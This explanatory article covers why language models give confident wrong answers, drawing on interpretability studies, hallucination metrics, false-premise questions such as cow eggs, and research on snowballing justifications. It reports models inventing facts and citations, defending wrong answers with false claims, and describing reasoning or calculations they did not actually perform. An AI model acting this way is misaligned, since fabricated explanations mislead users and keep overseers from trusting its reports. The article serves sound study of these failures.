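# Why language models give confident wrong explanations for simple facts, and what search and other tools change

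## How a language model answers a question and explains its answer

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models, which answer a question by writing text that continues it. Their answers to simple factual questions are usually right. Wrong answers tend to sound just as confident and often include reasons. For example, language models have written in replies to users that cow eggs are larger than chicken eggs, then explained why. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Letting a model search the web or run code removes many such errors but introduces some new ones.

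### Predicting the next token

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the sentence, so the numbers at the final "is" come to reflect the earlier words "capital" and "Dallas". Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. The model then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a made-up example, "Austin" gets 0.9, "Houston" gets 0.03, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. The model picks one token, usually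 the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. It produces an explanation the same way. Because the choice of each token involves chance, the same question can produce different answers. In *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, Freiberger (2025) asked ChatGPT several times how developers make models more accurate, and the list of methods kept changing.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

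Nothing in that formula refers to truth. The training text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the program has only examples of fluent language to go on. If enough people write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, pretraining pushes up the probability of "Sydney". (Freiberger offers this case as a simplification; current models get Canberra right.)

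*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that pretraining leads to some errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. The result applies to programs whose probabilities match the text well. It doesn't cover a program that always writes "I don't know", which makes no errors but is useless for predicting text. Large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. A pet's birthday is an arbitrary fact that follows no pattern, so a model has little to work from if the date appears once or never in that text. The text still contains thousands of sentences of the form "she was born on", so the model can write a fluent sentence with the wrong date. Fluent wording doesn't guarantee truth, because the model learns grammar and tone from all of the text but learns a rare fact from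 only a line or two.

### Where the facts are

A language model recalls facts using the same weights that produce its grammar, rather than looking them up in a list. The information it can state without consulting an outside source is called its parametric memory. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) places the recall of facts mainly in the MLP layers. Once the numbers at some position represent a subject, for instance by combining "Michael" and "Jordan", the fixed weights of an MLP layer add information associated with that subject. Researchers gathered evidence for this by altering the numbers inside a running model and observing what changed.

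Lindsey and colleagues did this with the Dallas sentence. They found that features for Texas were active between "Dallas" and "Austin". A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that stands for a recognisable concept. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, though the model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

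A model can store only a limited number of facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves, for simplified versions of these layers, that the number of associations they can hold grows in proportion to the number of weights, so bigger models can hold more. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) attributes most of the progress on factual questions without tools to models storing more facts, and much less to their getting better at distinguishing what they have stored from what they have not.

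Parametric memory also contains nothing from after training. When Freiberger asked for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, ChatGPT answered Malabo with 99% confidence. It attributed the remaining 1% to the possibility that, since its training, the country had moved its capital to Ciudad de la Paz as planned.

### From text predictor to assistant

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue text in the same way by giving it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format. The name is obscure, and the model continued with "pickleball". When they asked the question in the chat format, it answered with an apology and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

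Post-training shapes how a language model answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, as Freiberger describes it, people pair many prompts with ideal replies, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar replies more probable. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate many of the model's outputs, and a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings. The algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

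This last step rewards replies that people are predicted to approve of. People presumably approve of true answers, and training on human feedback has improved truthfulness on several tests, according to the review of earlier work in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). According to the same review, reward models are imperfect proxies for truth, and training against them can favour replies that only sound plausible. A rater who does not know the fact has to judge the answer mostly by how it reads.

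Post-training builds the mechanism behind the Batkin refusal, and that mechanism can misfire. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in the chat format, features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated the familiarity features even though the model had no paper of his to offer. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model refused. In this case, at least, the refusal depended on whether the name was familiar rather than on whether the model had the fact.

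### Three things that can be wrong

When a user asks a model "why?", the model writes its explanation by the same process it used to write its answer. The user could be asking for a world explanation, which is an account of why a fact about the world holds, or a self-explanation, which is an account of how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how it got there, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is a valid way to get 95, but the model had not used it. One internal pathway had estimated the total at about 92, another had worked out that the last digit must be 5, and the two together gave 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation differed from the computation because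 the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do sums separately, with no method to copy.

With small changes the same sum shows each kind of failure by itself. Only the last row is what the model really wrote.

| What fails | Answer | World explanation | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer (invented) | 94 | 6 + 9 = 15, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; so 95 | "I combined a rough estimate with a last digit" |
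| The world explanation (invented) | 95 | 6 + 9 = 14, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; so 95 | "I combined a rough estimate with a last digit" |
| The self-explanation (observed) | 95 | 6 + 9 = 15, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; so 95 | "I added the ones and carried the 1" |

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons reflect what actually produced the answer. If something else determined the answer and the model produced reasons to fit it, those reasons are a post-hoc rationalisation. Anyone can check the first two columns by hand, but a research team needed a method for looking inside the model to check the third.

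### Written reasoning, retrieval and tools

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Each written step becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the step can change the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they reply. The written steps can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to work out the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that they could find no trace of.

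Retrieval means fetching documents, often by web search, and putting them in the model's input before it answers. This gives the model more text to continue from without changing its weights. Retrieval can supply a fact that parametric memory lacks if the documents are correct.

In tool use, the model writes a request to an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and receives the result as further input. Whether a model had tools matters a good deal when interpreting its mistakes. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT had browsing on by default, but many requests from other software to the same models did not use browsing.

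### Counting errors

Graders of short factual questions commonly sort answers into right, wrong and not attempted. Declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", is called abstention. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Dividing by all 100 questions gives an accuracy of 60% and an error rate of 30%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, instead defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, which here is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

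| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Error rate | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Abstention rate | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Hallucination rate (Jackson and colleagues) | 30 / (30 + 10) | 75% |

The 30% and the 75% are based on the same 30 wrong answers. A user who wants to know how often a reply will be false needs the 30% error rate. The 75% is how often the model guesses wrongly when it does not have the right answer.

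Mixing the two measures leads to bad comparisons. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, the GPT-5 card gives a "hallucination rate" of 46% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, both working without web access. These are error rates over all questions, so they make o3 look far more careful, although both models almost always gave an answer. o3 made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, 54% against 24%. Recalculated with the formula of Jackson and colleagues, both models' rates are about 99% or 100%. A less accurate model can also have a lower hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis's results of November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, against 39% and 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

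Other published rates count units other than questions. Elsewhere in the GPT-5 card, "hallucination rate" means the share of individual factual claims that contain an error. A reply with 20 claims, one of them badly wrong, scores 5% on that measure, but it counts in full towards the card's other figure, the share of replies with at least one major error. The company Vectara has models summarise articles that it supplies. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that Vectara's rate concerns statements that the supplied text does not support, so it gives little information about what a model can recall unaided. Sometimes the denominator is missing, as in OpenAI's definition of its rate on a test called PersonQA, "checking how often the model hallucinated". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quotes that definition, reproduced an OpenAI table in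 which the rate rose from 16% for the older o1 to 33% for o3, a rise that made headlines.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. They also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Even a perfectly calibrated model may give no sign of which answers are wrong, as would happen if the model in the worked example attached 67% confidence to each of its 90 answers, including the 30 errors. Yona and colleagues use the term "discrimination" for the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gave a right answer higher confidence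 than a wrong one about 71% of the time, which is within the range they found in published studies. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining, that model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

A model's stated confidence is also generated text. When Freiberger asked where the 99% for Malabo came from, ChatGPT replied that it was a qualitative estimate, not a direct reading of internal probabilities. That may be true, but the reply is also a self-explanation, and the example of adding 36 and 59 is a reason not to accept it without other evidence.

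### The word "hallucination"

Not everyone likes the term "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, and Kalai and colleagues concede that a model's errors are fundamentally different. Some writers prefer "confabulation". Willison (2023) explains in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that in psychiatry this means replacing a gap in memory with a falsehood that one believes. The Karpathy answer fits this definition fairly well, since the model filled a gap with something plausible, and Anthropic uses "confabulate" for such cases. The objection is that the word still implies a mind with beliefs. Willison accepts this, and also that lying implies an intent which models lack, but he would rather tell the public that ChatGPT lies because people understand the warning at once. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame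 for Its Mistakes* proposes the term "bullshit" instead.

Disagreement over what "hallucination" covers matters more in practice, because it changes how many hallucinations are counted. *GPTs and Hallucination* (Waldo and Boussard, 2024) applies the term to any realistic-looking reply that is false, nonsensical or inconsistent with the prompt. Yona and colleagues want to reserve it for confident errors. A wrong date after "I'm not sure, but possibly" is a hallucination under the first definition but an honest guess under the second.

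## Cow eggs and other questions with a false premise

Anyone who answers "yes" or "no" to "Have you stopped smoking?" concedes that they once smoked. Similarly, the question "Which is larger, a cow's egg or a chicken's?" assumes that cows lay eggs, and either answer accepts that assumption. An untrue assumption in a question is called a false presupposition. A good reply has to reject it, but language models have often answered the question instead.

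### What ChatGPT wrote about cow eggs

Weeblr's *AI hallucinations*, a page of documentation from a software company, reproduces a complete ChatGPT reply from April 2023 to a question about how to tell a chicken egg from a cow egg. ChatGPT wrote that chicken eggs are typically smaller, and that cow eggs have a thicker shell and a bigger, richer, more orange yolk. It added that cow eggs are less common in most Western countries, but that specialty shops and local farmers may have them, and it suggested asking the seller if in doubt.

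In the same reply, ChatGPT wrote that cow eggs are "also known as 'duck eggs'", which may explain most of the rest. Duck eggs are larger than chicken eggs, with thicker shells and bigger, richer yolks, and people in many Western countries buy them from farms and specialty shops. ChatGPT seems to have written a fair description of a duck egg under the wrong name. This is a guess from the wording, since nobody examined the model's internal activity while it wrote, but it accounts for details, such as the shops, that have nothing to do with the size of a cow.

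Other accounts of cow-egg answers are screenshots and recollections that users posted, usually without naming the model version or showing the earlier conversation. When one such screenshot reached a home-automation forum, a member reported asking ChatGPT the question directly and being told that there is no such thing as a cow egg. The member suspected that the screenshot left out earlier prompts that had led ChatGPT into creative writing. Both answers could be genuine, because the same question can produce different answers and OpenAI kept changing the model. Another user reported that smaller models said a rabbit's egg measures 5 to 8 centimetres and is smaller than a cow's. An online commenter recalled a story from a podcast in which a model named the elephant as the mammal with the largest eggs, then argued with the user about it.

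### Which animals lay eggs

The only mammals that lay eggs are the monotremes, a group made up of the platypus and four species of echidna. Their eggs are leathery, as Wible explains on the Carnegie Museum of Natural History website, and a platypus lays one to three a year. So the question of which mammal lays the largest eggs has a true premise, and its answer must be one of those five species. A model that answers "elephant" has wrongly treated every mammal as a candidate, which is a different mistake from describing cow eggs.

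Cows do have egg cells, each a little over a tenth of a millimetre across. The yolk of a hen's egg is also a single cell, about three centimetres wide. A model's answer that a cow's egg is larger than a chicken's is therefore wrong whether "egg" means a laid egg or an egg cell.

Bigger birds tend to lay bigger eggs. The egg of the elephant bird, an extinct giant from Madagascar, measures 33 by 24 centimetres and has roughly the volume of 200 chicken eggs or 10,000 hummingbird eggs, according to Google Arts & Culture's museum record *Elephant Bird and Hummingbird eggs*. But egg size follows body size only loosely. An average ostrich egg weighs only 1.4% as much as its mother, while a kiwi egg weighs 15 to 22% as much, according to IFLScience's *Big Egg Is So Big*. The pattern also fails across different groups of animals. Many dinosaurs were far heavier than any bird, yet the largest known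 eggs of non-avian dinosaurs are smaller than the largest bird eggs, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Bigger Brains, Bigger Babies*.

### Accepting the premise, then borrowing a rule

An answer such as "the cow's egg is larger, because cows are larger animals" starts from the false premise that cows lay eggs, then applies the rule that larger animals lay larger eggs, which works fairly well for birds. The explanation sounds reasonable because a sensible person might use the same rule for an unfamiliar bird.

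Pretraining helps explain why a model would accept a false premise. People who write "which is larger, A or B?" nearly always have two real things in mind, and the text that follows usually names one of them, so a continuation that names one is far more probable than one that disputes the question. Post-training should correct for this, but Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mechanism behind "I can't answer that" switched off when a name was familiar. "Cow", "chicken" and "egg" are all very familiar words. If ChatGPT has a similar mechanism, which nobody has shown, a question about cow eggs would probably switch it off too.

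Models have also applied rules too broadly when the question contained no false premise. Language Log's *Conversations with GPT-3* reproduces a conversation in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote that all ducks lay eggs. "Ducks lay eggs" is a good generalisation, but drakes don't lay them. In another conversation, GPT-3 correctly wrote that roosters do not lay eggs, but then wrote that roosters and chickens are two different types of poultry.

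### Feathers, water, stars and logarithms

*When you ask an LLM a silly question…*, a post about search skills, gives two chatbots' full answers when asked whether cow feathers or goose feathers are better for stuffing a pillow. Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, described cow feathers as cheaper, easier to get and possibly more hypoallergenic, but less soft and quicker to break down. ChatGPT wrote that cow feathers are heavier and denser, make a firmer pillow and are usually used in cheaper ones. Both replies follow the pattern of any comparison between a premium product and a budget one. Both also favour goose feathers for softness, so a shopper who followed the advice would get a good pillow but would wrongly believe that cows have feathers.

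Another question in the same post was whether a pound cake or a pound of science would be the better insulator. Bard chose the pound of science, saying that science includes physics and chemistry, which help people design insulating materials. ChatGPT replied that the question did not make much sense.

In January 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were collecting errors of this sort from the public. Their list grew to about a hundred entries in six days, most of them from ChatGPT. People sent in only failures, so the list can't show how often ChatGPT went wrong, but it does preserve the wording of many questions.

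Henry Minsky asked ChatGPT which has more water in it if he pours a cup of water from a tall thin glass into a wide pot. ChatGPT answered that the pot has more, which is literally correct because the glass is now empty. But it explained that a wide pot has a larger volume, so the same amount of water becomes more water once it is in the pot. This explanation is wrong because it confuses how much a container can hold with how much is in it.

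Max Little asked ChatGPT for a scientific explanation of why genes code for different types of stars. He reported that it merged incompatible ideas into a plausible-sounding mixture and would also cite publications that do not exist. He also asked why some positive real numbers are too large to have a natural logarithm. Every positive real number has exactly one, which is the power to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give that number. Even for 10^100, it is only about 230. ChatGPT nonetheless explained the supposed limit, and when Little asked for a proof, it wrote one with at least a couple of logical flaws.

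In each case, the false statement resembles a true one. The last column below is an interpretation, because these reports cover only what the models wrote, not how they arrived at it.

| Question | False assumption | True statement nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Is a cow's egg or a chicken's larger? | Cows lay eggs | Larger birds tend to lay larger eggs |
| Are cow feathers or goose feathers better for pillows? | Cows have feathers | Cheaper pillows tend to have coarser filling |
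| Which has more water after pouring, the glass or the pot? | None, but the reply assumed that pouring changes the amount | A wide pot can hold more than a thin glass |
| Why do genes code for types of stars? | Stars have genes | Genes shape the traits of living things |
| Why are some positive numbers too large to have a logarithm? | Some positive numbers have no logarithm | Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm |

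### When the model has the fact

Some entries on the list suggest that ChatGPT could give a wrong explanation even when it was able to produce the right information. One contributor asked for a scientific explanation of why water retains a memory of substances that dilution has completely removed. This is the central idea of homeopathy, and ChatGPT presented it as established science. The same contributor noted that ChatGPT disputed claims in favour of homeopathy when a question used the word "homeopathy".

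Thera Crane found a longer example. Crane had read linguistic work on presuppositions and wondered whether ChatGPT would take the bait in the way that people do. The opening question was whether to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on a Friday the 13th. ChatGPT replied that Friday the 13th is only a superstition. It then confirmed the date, and when Crane asked directly when New Year's Day was, it gave Friday, January 13. A few lines later in the same reply it wrote that many countries celebrate New Year's Day on January 1. Further questions put New Year's Eve on Thursday, December 29, and the gap between the two days at four days. (January 1, 2023 was a Sunday.)

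Crane's direct question came too late because the conversation already contained two replies that accepted the false date, and a model continues from all the text in the conversation, including its own mistakes. A user who suspects a premise would do better to test it by itself in a new conversation, with a question such as "Do cows lay eggs?", where one of the obvious replies is correct. The next case, about prime numbers, covers how a model defends a wrong first answer.

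### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for The Economist, describes questions that Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender put to GPT-3. The model gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel. It dated Egypt's second journey across the Golden Gate Bridge to October 13, 2017, and wrote that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. When they asked why President Obama does not have a prime number of friends, it replied that he is not a prime number.

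Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 did not understand what it was writing and was unaware that it did not. On his account, the model looks knowledgeable when the enormous amount of text it draws on contains an answer. Nobody had written about dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, so the model produced random words in the same confident tone, writing that the galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts. He argued that most users never see this because they ask questions that published text already answers. He allowed that later systems, which might combine language with perception and physical action, could come to recognise absurd questions.

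An essay from Marcus's newsletter, republished in Communications of the ACM, argued that ChatGPT made all the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors, and that OpenAI's training method made this inevitable. If that is right, better prompts and larger models would hide the problem without removing it.

### The "yo be real" test

Others replied that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense but had no cue to point it out. A model that continues text will treat a list of questions and answers as a quiz in which every question gets an answer. That argument predates Hofstadter's essay. Kevin Lacker had found that GPT-3 answered that the sun and a blade of grass each have one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an introduction to Lacker's prompt, which described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. The introduction included two examples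 of nonsense.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested this idea on about 50 questions. With Cammarata's introduction, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of about 36% as the first word of its reply to "How many bonks are in a quoit?". The next most likely word, "A", had 17.5%. When the tester typed in "A", the model generated the claim that a quoit has two bonks. The model could produce either the objection or the invented fact, and the introduction made the objection more likely.

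For the main test, the prompt contained more examples of both kinds, and the tester set the model to choose the most probable token every time. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It rejected "How many kidneys does a pencil have?" but answered "Two" when asked the same question about a cow. It missed only a request for the volume of a square, which it answered with a formula.

GPT-3 did less well on sensible questions, accepting 29 out of 36. Five of the seven it rejected were questions nobody could have answered, such as one asking for the password to a stranger's email account. The other two asked what the address of San Francisco City Hall is and why so many people still think communism is a good idea. Small features of the prompt also had large effects. At first GPT-3 called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, apparently because both examples in the prompt that began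 with "How" were nonsense. Adding two ordinary "How" questions to the prompt fixed this. GPT-3 also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", which resembled a nonsense example about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen.

False alarms matter a lot when nonsense is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions are nonsense. At the rates in this test, GPT-3 would catch about 93 of them. Leaving out the unanswerable questions, it wrongly rejected 2 of 26 sensible ones, so it would also reject about 760 of the 9,900 sensible questions. Only about one objection in nine would be justified. The sample is too small for these figures to be precise, but an assistant that objected so often would be tiresome to use.

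After Hofstadter's essay appeared, rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried the same approach in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. In the prompt, rictic told GPT-3 to write "yo be real" if a question was nonsense and to answer if it concerned something that had really happened. For each turn, rictic flipped a coin to choose between a real question and a nonsensical one. In the first and only attempt, the model reliably told the two apart. In the same post, rictic noted that one of Hofstadter's examples was a poor choice, because in 2015 a Sudanese refugee had very nearly walked from France to England through the Channel Tunnel.

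### Davis's counter-test

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, largely regardless of whether they made sense. To test this, he asked unusual but meaningful questions. He also allowed a third reply, "I don't know", so that the model would not have to answer "yo be real" when it lacked a fact. He published every question he tried with this prompt, about 25.

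GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets) and when he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's licence, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the seven questions it did answer, it got five right. Davis concluded that the model sorted questions into the three groups better than chance but not reliably, and he noted that his sample was very small.

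Readers who repeated the LessWrong test got mixed results. One asked GPT-3 about the great-grandparents of US president Warren Harding, and it called the question nonsense. Another asked the same question and got wrong names. When the second reader used settings that generated 20 replies and kept the best, GPT-3 gave more careful answers to other obscure questions, many of the form "There is no record of…". The same model could look better or worse depending on how a tester sampled from it.

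Davis's idea helps explain why the question about cow eggs is harder than the one about Egypt and a bridge. "Egypt" and "transported" rarely occur together, so the wording alone suggests that something is wrong. Cows and eggs often appear together, on farms and in recipes, and so do feathers and pillows. A model that mainly detected strange combinations of words would catch the false premise about Egypt but miss the ones about cow eggs and cow feathers. ChatGPT's answers fit this, since it accepted cow feathers in pillows and rejected the pound of science, but two questions are not much evidence.

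### How much the warning helps

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected to the whole method because telling a model that some questions are nonsense makes nonsense much easier to detect. The commenter guessed that a model treats the chance of a nonsense question as about 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use and about 1 in 3 after such a warning.

Bayes' rule shows how big that difference is. The odds that a question is nonsense, given its wording, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more probable that wording is in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. Suppose the model objects when the probability of nonsense reaches 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. If it starts from a probability of 1 in 10,000, the wording must be about 40,000 times more probable in a nonsense question. If it starts from 1 in 3, which is odds of 1 to 2, a factor of 8 is enough. Crude clues could supply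 that much, such as the commenter's example that "Obama" and "prime number" come from very different subjects.

Some readers answered that GPT-3 without the warning is only continuing a text, not judging questions. The commenter was sceptical, because a program that predicts what people write should also predict that people object to nonsense. The argument seems sound for ordinary use. People who believe a false premise won't warn the model about it, so a method that depends on a warning can't protect them. The argument does less to support Hofstadter's stronger claim that there are no concepts behind the answers. A person with good concepts can also miss a false premise when nothing has put them on guard, and ChatGPT's replies about homeopathy suggest that a model can have the right information and still not use it.

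After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a commenter on the same post reported that it handled these questions correctly without the "yo be real" instruction. Another user later published answers in which ChatGPT stated that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that fried eggs do not eat. By then the questions were famous, and the correct answers may have been in newer models' training text. The reply that Weeblr recorded dates from five months after ChatGPT's release, so doing well on Hofstadter's list did not guarantee a correct answer about cow eggs.

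## Prime numbers and the defence of a wrong first answer

A model can also give a false explanation when the question contains no false assumption. For example, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, was asked whether 9791 is prime, meaning that its only factors are 1 and itself. It answered that 9791 is not prime because it can be factored into 13 × 751. But 9791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9763. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 9791 is not divisible by 13.

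In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected hundreds of cases of what they call snowballing. A model gives a wrong answer, then supports it with another false statement, which it rejects when asked about it separately.

### Three sets of questions

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, designed so that a model defending a wrong answer would have to make a false claim that is easy to check. The first set asked whether a number was prime, using only randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always "yes". The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, using only pairs for which no such senator existed. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, using only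 cases where no such route existed.

The researchers put the questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to GPT-4. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and they justified every wrong answer. The researchers then took the factor, senator or flight from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session.

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False justifications it later rejected |
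|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 339 of 500 (68%) | 125 of 339 (37%) |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 374 of 500 (75%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 of 500 (31%) | 98 of 153 (64%) |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 of 500 (87%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 of 500 (82%) | 396 of 410 (97%) |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 of 500 (88%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |

In the paper's headline figures, which are averages over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The 67% should be about 66%, because the paper gives 98 out of 153 as 69% when it is 64%. For the conference version, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added Meta's Llama 2 70B, which got 67% of the questions wrong and recognised 94% of its false justifications.

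The error rates are easy to misread because every question in a set has the same right answer. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, and the share is about 28% among those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A model that can't work out the answer and guesses "no" would usually be right about a number picked at random, but it would be wrong about every number in this all-prime set. The 75% error rate therefore shows how strongly GPT-4 leaned towards "no", not how often it misjudges numbers in general. When the researchers repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong. It may have been leaning further towards "no" rather than getting worse at arithmetic.

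### One wrong answer, token by token

GPT-4's reply about 9791 began, "No, 9791 is not a prime number. It can be factored into 13 × 751." The reply is easiest to follow if we count each word or number as one token.

A person checking by hand whether 9791 is prime would divide it by each of the 25 primes up to 97, because any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, here about 98.9. The model has to produce its first token right after the question, before it has written out any of these divisions. It outputs "No" because that is the most probable token.

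That "No" is now part of the text the model is continuing. People who answer "No" to such a question go on to write that the number is not prime, and often give its factors. The model does the same, and writes "It can be factored into". Almost any sentence that starts this way continues with a number. The number in the question is prime, so it has no proper factorisation, but the model still has to produce a token, and it produces "13".

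After "13 ×", the model had to produce a second factor. It wrote 751, which is close to 9791 ÷ 13 (about 753.2), but 13 × 751 ends in 3 and 9791 ends in 1. In the paper's other examples, GPT-4 gave 13 × 745 for 9677 (the product is 9685) and 3 × 3577 for 10733 (the product is 10731). In all three cases, the second factor is within 0.3% of the true quotient. GPT-4 seems to have made a good estimate of a factor that doesn't exist, though nobody examined its internal activity to check.

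The model could still have stopped and written that its first answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in a few cases. They suggest that it is rare because people usually correct their mistakes before publishing, so pretraining data contains few examples of a writer correcting an error partway through a text.

### Why the order matters

Let q be the question, a the answer and r the reasons. When the answer comes first, the probability of the whole reply is

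P(a | q) × P(r | q, a).

The answer depends only on the question, while the reasons depend on both the question and the answer. However good the reasons are, they come too late to change the answer. When the reasons come first, the probability is

P(r | q) × P(a | q, r),

and the answer can depend on them.

This matters most for questions that take several steps. A model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Finding out whether flights connect two cities, for example, means following one flight after another, and a longer route takes more steps. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the type of program behind these models. It shows that no transformer can solve the flight problem in a single pass for networks of every size, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Writing out the steps gets around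 this limit because each new token brings another pass, which can use the results already written. The theorem doesn't prove that identifying primes between 1,000 and 20,000 is too hard for a single pass, since a model could in principle memorise all 2,094 of them.

Changing how the model picks its tokens did not consistently reduce errors. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that gives less probable tokens a better chance, and GPT-4's average error rate went from 83% to 82%. With Llama 2 they also tried beam search, which tracks several possible replies and chooses the most probable one overall. The error rate fell from 50% to 35% on primes but rose from 53% to 73% on senators.

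*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to wrong text already in the conversation, which strengthens the model's association with a particular false continuation. On this account, it matters little whether the user or the model wrote the first false statement. This fits ChatGPT's growing confusion about New Year's Day after it accepted the wrong date.

### Whether the models knew better

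Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model sometimes hallucinates even when it has the relevant fact. Their best evidence comes from asking GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale, writing that he finished at Bowdoin College in 1827 and then went to Pennsylvania's law school. Asked separately where Hale had studied, it rejected Pennsylvania and named Bowdoin. Its first answer had included the right college, along with a false claim about law school that made Hale fit the "Yes".

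The evidence from primes is weaker because the right answer to the follow-up questions about factors was always "no", which is also a good guess. For example, 12 out of every 13 numbers are not divisible by 13. GPT-4 may have been guessing both when it denied that 9791 is prime and when it denied that 13 divides it.

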